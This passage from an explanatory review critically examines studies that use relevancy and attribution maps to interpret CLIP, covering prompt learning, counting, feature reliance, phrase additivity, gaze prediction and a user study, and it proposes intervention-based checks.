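If CLIP neglects important words, pushing their relevance up should improve its results. Paiss and colleagues tried this first on classification. They started from CoOp, a method that replaces the words in a template such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors. With only one training photograph per class, the learned vectors can easily pick up irrelevant details of that photograph. For each class $c$, Paiss and colleagues therefore measured how relevant the class name was compared with the rest of the prompt:

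$$S(c)=\frac{\max_{W\in c}R(W)}{\sum_{U\notin c}R(U)}$$

$R(W)$ is the relevance of word $W$, and the sum covers everything in the prompt outside the class name. An extra term in the training loss rewards a high $S$ for the correct class and penalises it for the wrong ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet with 16 learned vectors.

| Image encoder | Hand-written prompt | CoOp | CoOp with the relevance term |
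|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.18 | 54.45 | 58.13 |
| ResNet-101 | 61.62 | 57.84 | 61.76 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.05 | 57.64 | 62.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.73 | 63.66 | 67.09 |

Accuracy doesn't depend on the maps, so the improvement over CoOp is evidence that the relevance scores contain useful information. However, the new prompts do about as well as the hand-written ones, which suggests that the extra term mostly corrects overfitting. With only four learned vectors, which leave less room to overfit, the gain was less than half as large on all four encoders. Another penalty that kept the learned vectors from outweighing the class name might have worked too. A control with shuffled relevance scores would help settle this.

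The second test used StyleCLIP, which edits a photograph of a face to increase its CLIP similarity to a text. Given the text "a person with purple hair", it sometimes coloured the shirt and the background instead. Paiss and colleagues added a reward for the relevance of "purple" and "hair", and 46 people rated how well the results matched the text on a scale from 1 to 5. With the reward, the average rating rose from 1.17 to 2.29 for purple hair and from 2.92 to 4.28 for "a man with a beard", but the edited faces looked less like the original person.

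This comparison gives the new method an advantage, though. Paiss and colleagues tried eight strengths of the reward for each face, including zero, and kept the result with the highest CLIP score, but they ran ordinary StyleCLIP only once per face. They also left out the faces for which a strength of zero scored highest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having eight attempts to choose from.

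The most convincing result concerns image maps. Paiss and colleagues used a generator to place objects inside given boxes, with a reward for keeping each object's relevancy map inside its box. They then ran DETR, an object detector that uses neither CLIP nor the maps, on the generated images. Its average precision for the requested positions was 26.2 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for a baseline in which CLIP received only the inside of each box. The detections therefore indicate that pushing the map into the box moved the object there too. This is good evidence that Chefer maps can track where an object is, but the experiment didn't test neglected words.

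### Counting to ten

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), which has the same first author, includes the word swap that the noun study lacked. The researchers built CountBench, which has 540 images, each showing two to ten of some object. They wrote nine captions for each image, identical except for the number, and checked which one CLIP scored highest. The original ViT-B/32 model chose the right number 31.67 percent of the time. Guessing would give 11 percent, so CLIP makes some use of numbers but is usually wrong.

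They then fine-tuned CLIP on about 200,000 images with reliable counts. For each one, they made a false caption by changing the number, for example from "five dogs" to "eight dogs", and added this term to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{count}}=-\log\frac{\exp(e_I\cdot e_T)}{\exp(e_I\cdot e_T)+\exp(e_I\cdot e_{T'})}$$

Here $e_I$, $e_T$ and $e_{T'}$ are the embeddings of the image, the true caption and the false caption. Accuracy on CountBench rose to 75.93 percent, compared with 44.26 percent using the same counting images without the new false-caption term.

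The researchers used Chefer propagation to inspect the model before and after fine-tuning. In their example pictures, the number word had a much higher weight afterward. The image map also covered all the objects counted in the caption, while the original CLIP's map mainly marked one. They also varied the number in the text for a picture of five stars, and the fine-tuned model's map concentrated on the stars only when the number was "five". From this they concluded that the model had learned to connect the number with the right set of objects and wasn't using shortcuts.

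The word swap confirms that the number affects the score much more after fine-tuning. A test with the image generator Imagen supports this for the text encoder. When prompts asked for two to ten objects, Imagen produced the requested number in 50.18 percent of images with the fine-tuned encoder, up from 20.00 percent with the original.

The claim about shortcuts is much weaker, because it rests on a few maps. The failures listed in the paper include images whose objects form a grid typical of a different number, which suggests that the model relies partly on recognising familiar layouts. Painting out one of the five stars would be a better test. A model that counts should then score "four" highest, even if the remaining stars look like a typical group of five.

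A later replication, *CountCLIP* (2024), used 2,000 counting images instead of 200,000 and batches of 5 instead of 32,768. Its best accuracy on CountBench was 28.88 percent, compared with 27.5 percent before training, and the basic version of the recipe scored 22.59 percent. On 540 images, a gain of 1.4 points is about seven more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The recipe apparently doesn't work at such a small scale, but that isn't evidence against the original result.

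### Bananas, X-rays and coloured blocks

Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP maps to study which visual features CLIP relies on. The maps highlighted the yellow area in a photograph of a banana and in a colour drawing, where they did not highlight the black outline. In a pencil sketch, they highlighted the curve. Zhao and colleagues inferred that CLIP relies more on the yellow colour than on the curved shape when matching the word "banana".

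These are only three pictures, and a heat map can't show whether colour or shape raised the score, because the yellow patches are also the banana-shaped ones. CLIP may well rely on colour, but testing this would require changing colour and shape separately.

The medical example uses one chest X-ray. The original CLIP's map covered the whole lobe of the lung, and the words "defined" and "lobe" had high weights. In a version of CLIP fine-tuned on X-rays, the map marked the actual anomaly, and the important words included "opacities". This is the change one would hope for from fine-tuning, and the new map may be right. But it looks better because it agrees with a doctor, which is evidence of localisation and doesn't show that the model depends on the anomaly. One could test that by painting healthy tissue over the anomaly and checking whether the score falls more for the fine-tuned model than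 for the original CLIP.

Zhao and colleagues measured CLIP's use of attributes on a larger sample of 50 computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks and balls. They compared the maps for words such as "red" or "left" with outlines of the matching objects.

| Kind of word | Cosine between map and outline | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.665 | 0.042 |
| Shape | 0.596 | 0.022 |
| Material | 0.577 | 0.015 |
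| Size | 0.465 | 0.010 |
| Location | 0.276 | 0.011 |

They concluded that CLIP handles colour well, shape and material less well, and size and location badly. The order is plausible, but the correlations are all close to zero, so even the colour maps don't follow the outlines closely by that measure. The cosines are higher partly because neither the maps nor the outlines have negative values. In a follow-up, adding "left" to "sphere" didn't change the map's similarity to the outline, which fits the low weights that Paiss and colleagues found for words about position. One could easily confirm this without maps by comparing CLIP's scores for "left red ball" and "right red ball" on scenes with only one red ball.

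### Adding up the maps of single words

Zhao and colleagues also claim that CLIP breaks a phrase into words and adds up the matches. In a picture of several toys, the map for "toy" marked all of them, and adding a colour word shifted the map towards the toy of that colour. To test this, they took 60 COCO images, 30 with an adjective and a noun and 30 with a verb and a noun, and compared the map of each phrase with several combinations of the two single-word maps. A mismatched phrase contains a word that doesn't fit the image, such as "white horse" when no horse is white.

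| Combination of the word maps | Adjective and noun, matched | Adjective and noun, mismatched | Verb and noun, matched | Verb and noun, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Maximum | 0.962 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.581 | 0.723 | 0.540 |

High cosines are easy to get, so the 0.975 for matched adjectives and nouns is less impressive than it sounds. For example, two maps of three patches with values (1, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) have a cosine of 0.94, although the second is much flatter. Taking the larger of the two words' values at each position does nearly as well as adding the maps. The noun's map alone would be a useful baseline, especially since Zhao and colleagues report that the maps of mismatched phrases were very similar to the noun's map.

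Grad-ECLIP's design also makes additive maps likely. The text affects the map only through the gradient of the cosine, which depends linearly on the normalised text embedding. If the embedding of "young horse" is close to a weighted sum of the embeddings of "young" and "horse", then its map before clipping is close to the same weighted sum of the two words' maps, whatever the photograph shows. So the result probably comes from CLIP's text embeddings, and one could check this by comparing those embeddings without any images or maps.

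Zhao and colleagues also looked at the CLIP scores themselves, which gives a partial check on the idea that the words in a phrase simply add up. The idea held up reasonably well when the added word matched the image, with the word's own score accounting for 61 percent of the variation in the phrase's score. It held up poorly when the word didn't match, because the word's score accounted for only 11 percent of the variation and the phrase scored about the same as the noun alone.

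### A doll and a dollar

The link FIxLIP found between the word "doll" and a patch reading "dollar" also comes from a single picture. It was the strongest pair in the explanation, and Baniecki and colleagues say one could call the model right for the wrong reasons.

This claim has better support than the banana example, even though it rests on fewer pictures. FIxLIP masks parts of the image and caption, so a large value for a pair reflects how CLIP's score responded when those parts were missing. CLIP also reads text in images, as Jiang and colleagues showed in their test with misleading written words. In another example, from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, a search for "nine hearts" returned a picture containing the digit 9 and eleven hearts.

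It is less certain that the printed word explains this match. One could test this by blurring only the letters and comparing the drop in score with the drop after covering the doll. If the score stays high with the letters blurred, CLIP also relied on the doll itself.

### Predicting where people look

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) used CLIP attributions to model where people look. It started from a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, in which people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. After "the boy will eat", people tended to look at the cake before they heard the word "cake". After "the boy will move", they looked at things that are easy to move, such as a toy train or a ball.

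Shankar and colleagues ran integrated Jacobians, the pair method from the previous section, on the 18 original images with four CLIP models:

1. Compute a value for every pair of a word and a patch, using the full sentence.
2. Add up the values for the words heard so far.
3. Set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one.
4. Subtract the average share of the other objects from the share of the target object, here the cake.

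Before the final noun, the target's lead was 0.267 larger with verbs like "eat" than with verbs like "move". Once the sentence named the object, the difference shrank to 0.033, which isn't distinguishable from zero. All four models showed the effect before the noun. A comparison using only CLIP's text encoder and written object labels found just a weak trend in the same direction, so linking the words to the picture seems to matter.

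This result is interesting because CLIP isn't trained to predict the next word. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that it may come from a fixed association between "eat" and cakes rather than a prediction based on the sentence. They also excluded a fifth CLIP model because it gave negative values to the target object, and they chose the way of handling negative values that worked best. With only 18 images, such choices can affect the result.

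The value for "eat" can depend on the noun that comes after it, although Shankar and colleagues argue that the text encoder can't look ahead because each word attends only to earlier ones. They process the complete sentence, and the method differentiates the vector at the end token, which has attended to "cake". This doesn't by itself explain the difference between verbs, since both versions of the sentence end with the same noun, but "cake" may still strengthen the effect of "eat". Running the method on "the boy will eat the" would avoid the problem.

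Changing the verb is a real intervention, but the study measures its effect with the attributions. One could test the result without them by erasing the cake from the picture and comparing how much the scores for "the boy will eat" and "the boy will move" fall.

### Whether maps help people predict CLIP

In the Grad-ECLIP user study, 34 people predicted CLIP's preferred caption correctly 67.6 percent of the time without maps and 80.0 percent with them. Zhao and colleagues split ten randomly chosen images into two sets of five and swapped which set came with maps between participants, so differences in difficulty between the sets can't easily explain the gain.

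Practice could still explain the gain, since the maps always came in the second set. Zhao and colleagues chose this order so that seeing the maps wouldn't influence the answers given without them. But before each set, participants also saw a few practice examples with CLIP's scores. By the second set they had seen two rounds of these examples and answered five questions, so they may have learned how CLIP behaves even without the maps. The gain was 21 more correct answers out of 170. A second group that answered both sets without maps would show how much of the gain comes from practice.

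### Checks before drawing a conclusion

Zhao and colleagues warn that their observations rest on small sets of examples and that no explanation method is fully faithful. The studies in this section suggest some fairly easy ways to deal with both problems.

It helps to start by comparing the map with one from a second method, preferably one that works differently. Grad-ECLIP and Chefer propagation share much of their calculation, so they can produce the same error. FIxLIP or another masking method is a better check on either one. A claim is worth testing if both maps show the same main region, but maps that differ on this don't support a conclusion yet.

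Varying the prompt takes almost no effort. The counting study used wrong numbers, but an empty text, an absent object or a different phrasing also works. To test a claim about a particular word, a user can swap that word and record both the score and the map. If "left" and "right" give the same score on many suitable images, CLIP isn't using the word there, whatever weight the map assigns to it.

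The most important check is to edit the image and measure the score. The edit should change only the property in question. For the banana, that means changing colour and shape separately, as in this table of invented cosines with "a banana":

| Colour | Banana shape | Straight shape |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Here, changing the colour lowers the score by 0.04 and changing the shape lowers it by 0.06, so shape matters more, even though a map of the original photograph might highlight all the yellow patches. It also helps to record the score of a rival caption such as "a lemon", because if both scores fall equally, the edit may just have made the picture unlike CLIP's training images.

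To support a general claim about CLIP, the user then needs to repeat the edit on many images, chosen before looking at their maps, and report any images where the expected change didn't appear.
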